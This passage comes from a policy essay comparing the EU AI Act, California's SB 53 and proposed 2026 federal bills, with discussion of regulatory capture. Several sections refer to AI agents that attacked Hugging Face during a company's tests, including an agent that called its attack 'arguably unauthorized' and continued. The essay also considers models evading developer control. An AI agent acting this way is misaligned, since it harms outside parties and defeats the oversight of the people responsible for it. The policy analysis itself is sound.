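4. the same binding rules, plus voluntary codes of conduct for other AI
5. binding rules for all AI, whatever its risk

The Commission chose the fourth option. It thought a label would fail to address serious dangers, sector-by-sector rules would be inconsistent, and rules for all AI systems would impose costs where there was little harm to prevent. Answering the fifth question requires this sort of comparison, which SB 53's findings do not contain.

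The assessment estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that verification might add €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to between 5% and 9% of the system's price. A business using the system might spend another €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

Critics thought these figures far too low. The consultants who did the costing had also estimated that a company without a quality-management system would have to spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. A company with a hundred products would spend a few thousand euros on each, but for a small company with only one, the expense could exceed the product's price. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank opposed to the proposal, calculated that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. Researchers involved in the original costing replied that this estimate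 treated the worst case as typical, when many companies already did some of the required work and most AI systems wouldn't count as high-risk.

The last point depends on the assumption that 5% to 15% of AI systems would be high-risk. In 2023 a German institute, appliedAI, tried to classify 106 real systems and put 18% in the high-risk group, but couldn't decide about another 40%. Its sample may not have been typical, but if experts can't tell whether the law covers a system, companies will also have to pay lawyers to find out.

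The assessment was weaker on benefits, which it mostly described in words. According to Fry, this is hard to avoid because some AI technologies involve deep uncertainty, where nobody can calculate how likely or how bad an outcome is. Calling this a "risk" makes it sound more measurable than it is. She also argues that ranking risks requires a judgment about whose interests matter most, and that it tends to neglect marginalised groups. Both criticisms are fair, but any method that regulates some things before others requires such judgments. The Commission's tiers are at least public, so people can dispute them.

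### Proportionality

EU law required some comparison of this kind. The principle of proportionality, set out in Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union, bars the Union from doing more than is necessary to achieve its aims. The EU's courts ask whether a measure is suitable for its aim, whether a less burdensome one would achieve the same result, and whether the disadvantages are out of proportion to the aim. These tests overlap heavily with the third and fifth questions.

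A company will find it hard to get a law struck down on this ground, because judges usually intervene in complex political and economic choices only if a measure is manifestly inappropriate. This leaves policy to elected politicians, but a law can then be proportionate in the legal sense and still be worse than an alternative. The test also barely addresses the fourth question, since a measure could be suitable and necessary as written even if the office responsible for it has too few engineers.

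### The chapter added later

The Commission wrote its assessment before ChatGPT existed, and its proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Parliament and the EU's member governments added them during negotiations that ended in December 2023. Every provider of such a model must now keep technical documentation and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also test for systemic risks, reduce them, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, are presumed to belong to this group.

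This chapter seems to have had no comparable impact assessment. The EU's institutions have agreed that Parliament and the governments should assess their own substantial amendments when they think it appropriate and necessary, which leaves the decision to whoever proposes the amendments. An assessment could have compared the chapter with a proposal France, Germany and Italy made in November 2023, under which developers of these models would instead follow compulsory codes of conduct, without penalties at first. Negotiators rejected most of that proposal but published no estimate of what either approach would cost or prevent.

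The chapter could still be sound without the missing assessment, since few companies train such models and testing costs little compared with training. But the EU studied its rules for hiring software and medical devices most carefully, and regulated frontier developers after a few months of hurried bargaining.

In July 2026 the EU also postponed the part it had studied. Most high-risk duties were moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The main official reason was that the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready. That is a sensible reason to wait, but legislators had set the deadlines before the standards were finished, and companies that had prepared on time spent money earlier than they needed to. More than five years after the Commission published its cost estimates, there is still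 little experience to check them against.

So the less-studied chapter came into use first. By October 2026 the Commission had opened an investigation into Anthropic and OpenAI, Punto Informatico reported. An open investigation isn't evidence that either company broke the law, or that the Commission can make models safer. But the Commission can demand documents and examine a model, and SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no comparable power. The EU could also fine a developer with $20 billion in revenue up to $600 million, while SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation.

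### Both laws under the five questions

Both laws deal with harm to those who never agreed to the risk, such as a company whose computers an AI agent breaks into or an applicant whom a faulty hiring program rejects. The employer chooses the program, so the applicant can't switch to a different one.

California's reason for not relying on existing protections was that voluntary disclosure was patchy. That claim is narrow and well supported, and the scores for the White House commitments also suggest it is true. The European Commission argued in 2021 that opaque systems make existing rights hard to enforce. For example, someone who suspects that a program discriminated against her may never find the evidence to prove it. That is a good reason for record-keeping in high-risk uses, but testing whether a frontier model could help build a weapon needed a separate argument.

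The laws differ most in how directly they could reduce harm. SB 53 can reduce it only indirectly, if disclosure makes companies more careful or helps legislators write a better law. The EU can order a developer to correct a model or take it off the market, so it could prevent a disaster directly if its small staff noticed the danger in time.

California has given officials little power to abuse. The main risk is that an elected attorney general will pursue the company that is in the news and ignore its rivals, which is roughly what OpenAI alleges. Competence is a bigger worry, because few people understand these models and those who do are in demand. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, one Anthropic and one OpenAI. The European Commission has much more power, although companies can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts.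 It also wants Europe to have a successful AI industry, and the office that enforces its rules is expected to promote AI too. The American Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

The EU estimated the cost of one part of its law but not the other, and California didn't publish a cost estimate in its findings. Salib argues that, for laws of this kind, a company able to spend $100 million on training can afford to write down a safety plan and follow it. That argument is convincing for SB 53, but it wouldn't be enough to justify a power to withdraw a model that thousands of businesses depend on.

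### Whether disclosure needs less justification

Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI regulation should mainly help people understand the risks, at least for now. If they are right, a disclosure law can be worth passing before anyone knows whether the danger justifies stronger rules.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 15% chance that frontier models are seriously dangerous. A licensing law would cost $10 billion either way. It would prevent $50 billion of harm if the models are dangerous and nothing if they aren't. Its expected value is

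0.15 × $50 billion − $10 billion = −$2.5 billion

so legislators should reject it. Now suppose that a disclosure law costs $100 million and prevents no harm by itself. If the models are dangerous, though, it raises by q the chance that legislators will find out and pass the licensing law in time. In billions of dollars, its expected value is

0.15 × q × (50 − 10) − 0.1 = 6q − 0.1

This is positive if q is more than about 1.7%. On these numbers, the licence is not worth requiring, but a disclosure law is worth passing even if it has only a one-in-fifty chance of making the difference. An advocate of disclosure therefore needs much weaker evidence about the danger than an advocate of licensing does.

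Waiting for evidence is the worse choice, however, if the chance of serious danger is 40%, because licensing at once is then worth $10 billion and a disclosure law with a q of 50% is worth only $7.9 billion. These figures leave out any disaster that happens during the wait, which would make waiting worse still. The advocate must also answer the third question, because q is zero unless a disclosure law reveals the right things to people who will act on them. SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the most informative accident of the law's first year, so its q is lower than its supporters hoped. Legislators could easily raise it by widening the definition of an incident.

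Opponents reply that light rules become heavier over time. SB 53 has no expiry date, and a short legal duty can grow, as American environmental reviews did. OpenAI has already asked for more duties. But it did so after an accident exposed a gap, and legislators ought to amend their laws in response to accidents. It would be more worrying if duties grew without such a reason. An expiry date would force legislators to review the law, though it would also give lobbyists a chance to end a law that works.

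Other states may also pass their own rules. CSIS lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Salib argued in 2025 that a first state law can't create a confusing patchwork, and that later states would probably copy it. Later states have largely done so, but with differences. A developer now faces a 15-day deadline in California and will soon face a 72-hour one in New York. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that states could even measure training differently, so that a model would be covered in one state but not in another. SB 53 limits the problem a little by stopping cities from adding their own rules and by letting the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal reporting standard if an equally strict one appears. Unless Congress overrides the state laws, it will be up to the states to keep them compatible.

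False assurance is more serious, because it can make q negative. If SB 53 convinces legislators that they have dealt with the danger, and makes them 5 percentage points less likely to pass a stronger law when they need one, its expected value in the example falls to −$400 million. The first annual summary of incidents could have that effect. If the summary leaves out the attack on Hugging Face because nobody had to report it, a legislator who relies on it may conclude that there were few serious incidents in 2026.

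## The federal proposals of 2026 and the problem of capture

In 2026, members of Congress proposed both filling the gaps in California's law and replacing it altogether. Many of them had the same accidents in mind. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, six representatives from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act. One of them, Erin Houchin, saw the attack as a reason for reports and audits, and said such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

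Other members drew different conclusions. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy under which a developer could face criminal charges if it had reason to know that its agent could hack and took no reasonable precautions. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). All of these people think AI agents are dangerous, but that agreement doesn't help a legislator choose between requiring incident reports and imposing a ban.

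### What the proposals would do

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, first proposed a much broader law than the FRONTIER Act. On 4 June they released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that also dealt with jobs, cybersecurity and research (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Its main safety duties applied to companies that had trained a frontier model and had at least $500 million in annual revenue. *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) presents these duties as a national version of the best state rules. Developers would publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside audits.

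The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft and sorts developers by size. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers:

1. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents.
2. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish and follow a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit.
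3. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, must also hire a licensed outside verifier, who can see its unredacted records at any time.

The bill would correct two weaknesses in California's law. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so a company couldn't satisfy the law with vague answers. The bill's summary also counts loss of control as a critical incident without requiring that anyone be hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the July attack.

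It has its own gap, because a developer counts as large only if it meets both the revenue test and the spending test. A company that had spent $3 billion of investors' money on training but not yet sold anything would escape the framework and the audit. Requiring developers to meet only one of the two tests would fix this.

Verifiers would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That is the right comparison in principle, but nobody can estimate the chance of catastrophe with any precision. Verifiers might end up checking whether the company had followed its own procedures, because they can determine that.

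The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a new finding. The Secretary would have to give written reasons and, if the developer asked for a hearing, justify the order there. The developer could then go to court. These limits address much of what went wrong in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, but they wouldn't have stopped it. The bill makes this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, and Hegseth relied on a different ground.

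Trahan's CLAIM Act, a separate draft, would let people sue a developer when its AI system harms them by doing something that would be illegal for a person, according to the National Law Review. This could make OpenAI liable for a break-in that nobody there intended. But many crimes depend on what the offender knew or intended, and a court would have to decide what that means for software. A plaintiff has an unusually easy case when an agent calls an attack "arguably unauthorized" and then carries on.

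The most demanding of these proposals comes from Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Seattle. Her office's *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026) says that every AI company would need a federal charter to do business in the United States, as a national bank does. Congress would have to approve companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new National AI Charter Authority would approve the rest. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) adds that charters would need reapproval every ten years, that high-risk systems would need federal approval before release, and that government inspectors could order a shutdown directly.

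| Proposal | Who it covers | Main duties | Who enforces it | Effect on state law | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Frontier developers with at least $500 million in revenue | Safety plans, incident reports, audits | Federal and state officials | Blocks rules on model development for three years | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, in three tiers | Model reports for all; audits and outside verification for bigger developers | Commerce Department, federal and state attorneys general | Blocks new duties on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports | Introduced bill, in committee |
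| Anthropic's draft | Frontier developers | Safety frameworks, model reports, outside evaluation, incident reports | Commerce Department, which needs a judge's order to stop a model | Overrides rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Private draft |
| CLAIM Act | AI developers | Pay for harm their systems do | Injured people, in court | Leaves it in place | Discussion draft |
| Charter framework | Every "AI company" | Hold a charter, pass federal tests, keep AI separate from infrastructure | Congress, the charter authority, state attorneys general | Leaves it in place and lets states be stricter | Framework, not an introduced bill |

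Only the FRONTIER Act is a bill before Congress. The House sent it to two committees the day its sponsors introduced it, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and it had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November. Unfinished bills expire when a Congress ends, so unless it passes within weeks, a member will have to reintroduce it in January.

### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic confirmed on 16 October that it was showing members of Congress a bill it had written, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports. The routine duties resemble those in the FRONTIER Act. The clauses on stopping a model are more distinctive, and BusinessToday's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, relaying Politico, gives the steps:

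1. Outside evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department and paid by the developer, periodically assess the developer and its models.
2. An evaluator who finds an imminent danger of a listed kind must tell the department within 72 hours.
3. If the department agrees, it can ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model.
4. The judge decides. The department can't suspend the model itself, and no other federal agency may do so either.

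The danger must be foreseeable and imminent, and it must threaten either more than $1 billion in damage or the death or severe injury of more than 50 people. It must also come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control.

These numbers come from laws like California's SB 53, where they help define what a company must write about. In Anthropic's draft, they determine whether the government may act, so a lot depends on how "imminent" is interpreted. Suppose a model had a 1% chance each year of helping somebody start an epidemic that killed 10 million people. That would average 100,000 deaths a year, but a judge could reasonably say that no disaster was imminent. Congress could reduce this problem by treating an irreversible step, such as publishing a dangerous model's files, as imminent harm even if the first attack is still a year away.

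The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes the judge's role easier to defend. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours in an emergency, so requiring a court order needn't cause a long delay. The 72-hour limit might cause a longer one. An evaluator watching OpenAI's agents in July could have met that limit and still reported too late to protect Hugging Face. The procedure suits a planned release much better than an escape already in progress.

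Anthropic also has its own reason to want a judge involved. The Commerce Department's export controls on Claude Fable 5 in June forced the company to withdraw its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. A commentary by the Institute for Law & AI called this a "de facto licensing regime" and a reason to pass a proper statute. According to S&P Global, Jeffrey Kessler, the official responsible, acknowledged that the kind of letter he used doesn't necessarily go through the usual interagency review. Anthropic replied that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair process set out in law. Jayapal also criticised the episode as ad hoc enforcement, but her remedy is nearly the opposite of Anthropic's, because she would let inspectors shut a model down by direct order.

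Charlie Bullock, who wrote *Radical Optionality* with Winter, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. That seems right, because under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary can stop a model first and defend the decision afterwards, the government licenses the verifiers, and Congress gets a yearly report on whether they are independent. Both proposals let the developer pay its own examiner. Anthropic's draft forbids payment that depends on the result, which rules out a bonus for a clean report, but it apparently still lets a company switch to a more lenient examiner the next time.

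### The draft and the charter under the five questions

Anthropic's draft deals with harms that fall mostly on strangers. The charter framework covers much more, including copyright, surveillance pricing and workers' pay. The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), an essay by Jayapal, opens with a 19-year-old called Sam who, by her account, died after ChatGPT gave him false medical advice about drugs. Sam chose to use the chatbot, but he couldn't have known that its advice was dangerous, so there may be a good case for protecting people like him. That case is different from the one about epidemics, and a single charter makes it hard to accept one without the other.

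The two proposals also need different evidence that existing protections fall short. Anthropic can point to disasters no company could pay for, and to the limits of disclosure. It wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it had supported the state transparency laws but that transparency was "no longer sufficient". Jayapal also has to show that copyright, labour and antitrust law are all inadequate, and some of them may be. She argues that Congress's piecemeal approach to big technology companies has failed, but it may have failed because the individual measures were weak, in which case stronger ones would be enough.

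The charter's broad reach is an advantage in reducing the harm. Officials would test a high-risk system themselves before release and could switch it off later, instead of waiting for an evaluator whom the developer pays. But approval before release wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a company's own tests. A shutdown order helps only if inspectors know that something is wrong, and it can't reach copies that people have already downloaded. Other terms of the charter have little to do with accidents. A rule that a company may own AI systems or AI infrastructure, but not both, might make markets more competitive without making any agent easier to control.

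The charter does worst on trust, because Congress would vote on whether each large AI company may stay in business. Anthropic's draft divides the decision among an evaluator, a department and a judge, so no single official can punish a company. Under the charter, a president who called Anthropic a radical left company could press his allies to vote against it, and every company would have a strong reason to befriend whoever controlled the vote. The charter would also be hard to carry out, because Congress passes few laws in a year and a start-up can be worth $1 billion long before it trains anything dangerous.

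The costs differ just as much. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that Anthropic's June framework covered only developers earning more than $500 million a year from AI or spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The charter has no such limit, and the framework doesn't define "AI company", so the charter might cover a five-person firm that sells dental software. Someone who finds Anthropic's draft too weak could ask for government testing of frontier models alone, which would keep the charter's most useful safety measure at a small fraction of its cost.

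### Stigler's theory of capture

Many people distrust Anthropic's draft simply because Anthropic wrote it. The best theoretical support for their distrust comes from George Stigler, a Chicago economist who argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. He later won a Nobel prize, partly for this work.

Stigler's argument begins with how much each side has at stake. If a rule moves $3 billion a year from 300 million people to three companies, each person loses $10 and each company gains $1 billion. Hardly anybody will spend an afternoon fighting over $10, especially when other people's efforts would protect them anyway, while each company can sensibly spend tens of millions of dollars on lobbyists. Politicians then hear mostly from the companies, which can also help pay for their campaigns.

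Stigler thought that control over who may enter an industry is one of the things the industry most wants from government. He observed that the Civil Aeronautics Board hadn't allowed any new major airlines since its creation in 1938. A rule can keep out competitors even if it doesn't restrict entry directly, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A programme of tests and paperwork that costs $20 million a year equals 0.04% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in sales, but 40% for one with $50 million.

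He also tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits because heavy lorries took their freight, and farmers who owned lorries wanted high ones. Limits tended to be higher in states where farmers had more lorries, and where railways carried freight over long distances and so had less to fear from lorries. The outcome depended on which interest was stronger, and the regulated industry didn't always win. An AI law could also end up serving copyright holders, chip makers or the banks that buy AI systems.

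### Companies that ask for rules

The American Conservative applies Stigler's theory of capture to AI. Ann Coulter argues that companies warn of catastrophe so that Congress will crush their smaller rivals. She also says supporters of regulation contradict themselves, because they don't trust AI companies to regulate themselves but believe them when they ask for rules. But legislators can support regulation without believing the companies. They can read Anthropic's draft as a proposal from an interested party and judge it by what it would do.

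Her charge about smaller rivals fits the main proposals poorly. A start-up that spends $50 million on AI would fall below the FRONTIER Act's large tier, while its biggest competitors would have to pay for audits. Even the lowest tier applies only to companies that have paid for an enormous training run, and they can afford to write a report about it. A size threshold can still discourage a growing company from crossing it. But a rule that costs only the largest firms money is an odd way for them to keep out small ones. The charter, which big technology companies would probably hate, comes much closer to what Stigler described. It requires official permission to enter the industry, and established companies would have the lawyers to get it.

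Capture is more likely to produce a weak rule than a harsh one. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran a cryptocurrency exchange, asked Congress to put the Commodity Futures Trading Commission in charge of overseeing his industry. The Los Angeles Times says he did so because the commission was short of money, while the alternative regulator was aggressive and well funded. It compares this to OpenAI's proposal to make a small federal standards centre the main AI regulator. Congress has not formally authorised the centre, though the Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year for it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. A small centre might grow into a good regulator, but a company that wanted a weak one would make the same proposal.

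The FRONTIER Act is similarly open to capture. It authorises a Commerce official to raise the size thresholds by rule, but the sponsors' summary mentions no power to lower them. A company just above a threshold can therefore lobby the official every year to raise it, while anyone who wants it lowered has to persuade Congress.

Industries also lobby against rules, and Stigler's reasoning about stakes applies equally there. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and two technology trade groups supported the Great American AI Act, which would have blocked many state laws. But AI companies don't all want the same thing. In 2025 Anthropic lobbied against a federal ban on state AI laws, which angered White House officials who wanted the ban, according to *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025). A company that cared only about avoiding regulation would have had no reason to do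 this. Anthropic might have acted from conviction, to protect a reputation for safety that helps it sell Claude, or both.

One company can also delay a law it broadly supports. Newsquawk relays a report that Senators Thune and Cruz, both Republicans, and Klobuchar, a Democrat, were close to proposing a bill on advanced AI when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. This account is second-hand, but if it is right, the senators were waiting for the consent of a company their bill would regulate.

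### When a rule helps the company and the public

A rule can serve a company's interests and still be good. Coulter complains that Philip Morris lobbied for a law restricting cigarette advertising because newcomers needed advertisements more than Marlboro did. She may be right about the motive, but if seeing fewer advertisements kept some teenagers from starting to smoke, the law helped them as well as Philip Morris. The economist Bruce Yandle called such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists", because bootleggers supported laws closing bars on Sundays so they could sell illegal drink, while Baptists supported the same laws to stop people drinking.

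Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. Its proposals could be good or bad whether or not either accusation is true. Motive is still useful for deciding which clauses to examine most closely. For each clause that helps the company, a legislator can ask what the public would lose if Congress removed it.

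Requiring a judge's order makes Anthropic harder to punish, but it also benefits the public. Without it, officials could more easily punish any developer, and could use that power to silence companies that warned about risks. The public would lose very little if the government, rather than the companies, chose the evaluators. Congress could still charge the companies for the work, so they would mainly lose their influence over who examines them. The clause overriding state laws is harder to judge, because its value depends on whether the federal law is better than the state laws it replaces.

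### What happens to state laws

A company that operates nationally understandably objects to meeting one reporting deadline in California and another in New York. The FRONTIER Act would settle this by stopping states from adding new duties on frontier transparency, audits and incident reporting. It would preserve general laws, so Bonta could still sue OpenAI under California's consumer and nuisance laws. But California couldn't improve its own definition of a safety incident, even if the federal one worked badly.

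Labour and consumer groups objected to the earlier draft's override of state laws, and critics quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called it "a giveaway to the AI industry". The draft gave state attorneys general a role in enforcement but let the federal government halt their lawsuits by filing its own. Federal officials who sympathised with a developer could therefore take over a strong state case and settle it cheaply.

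Anthropic wrote in June that Congress shouldn't override state law unless the federal law was at least as strong as the company's own framework. Its draft bill in October would override state rules on three subjects. The framework listed four dangers, but the draft would let the government block a model over only three of them, leaving out AI systems that automate AI research. Anthropic could answer that automated research is dangerous mainly because it makes the other three worse. Still, the company is proposing to override state laws with a bill that omits part of what it said a strong law should cover.

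State laws offer some protection against capture because a lobby that wants weak rules has to win in Sacramento, Albany and Springfield as well as Washington. Under a federal override, it would only have to win in Washington. But involving more legislatures also creates more chances to pass a bad law, and one careless state could burden developers everywhere.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it overrides only state laws that are less strict. That would give companies little relief, because a company that obeyed the federal law would already be doing more than the weaker state laws require, and it would still have to obey the stricter ones. Obernolte hadn't signed on to the changes by the start of December, and Trahan may go ahead without him. A single national standard was the main thing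 the bill offered companies in return for new duties, so removing it may lose support the bill needs to pass.

### What the voters asked for

The elections of 3 November gave Democrats control of both houses from January. They will hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to join them. President Trump, who has dismissed calls to slow AI down as coming from "negative forces", could veto any bill that passed. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone voted.

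Committees can investigate without the president's signature, though. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, and from January they will be able to issue subpoenas. The election could therefore make more facts about AI accidents public well before it leads to a law.

Voters did seem to care about AI. In an exit poll, 56% called "AI and data centers" a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. But the question combined two subjects, and voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. A voter worried about electricity bills could have given the same answer as one worried about engineered viruses, and frontier safety laws would do little about electricity bills.

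An Annenberg survey from earlier in 2026 is easier to interpret. Hendrix reports that 65% of Americans in the survey, and 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. This is good evidence of dissatisfaction across party lines, but not of support for any particular measure.

People can want more regulation without trusting the regulator. In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults, about six in ten had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and about as many had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The accidents of 2026 may have changed these opinions.

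Public demand can justify giving elected officials the authority to act. The public bears the risk and would lose some of the benefits if regulation delayed useful models, so it is entitled to a large say in how much risk to accept for those benefits. Hadfield and Freedman thought companies had no right to make that tradeoff alone. A majority can also reasonably tell Congress to fund research into which measures work.

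But public support doesn't make a measure effective. Even if 90% of voters supported compulsory audits, auditors would be no better at telling a dangerous model from a safe one. A more useful poll would describe a particular measure, say what it might cost, and ask whether people would still want it if experts gave it only a modest chance of success. Legislators would then know how much uncertainty the public would accept, though they would still need other evidence of how likely the measure was to work.
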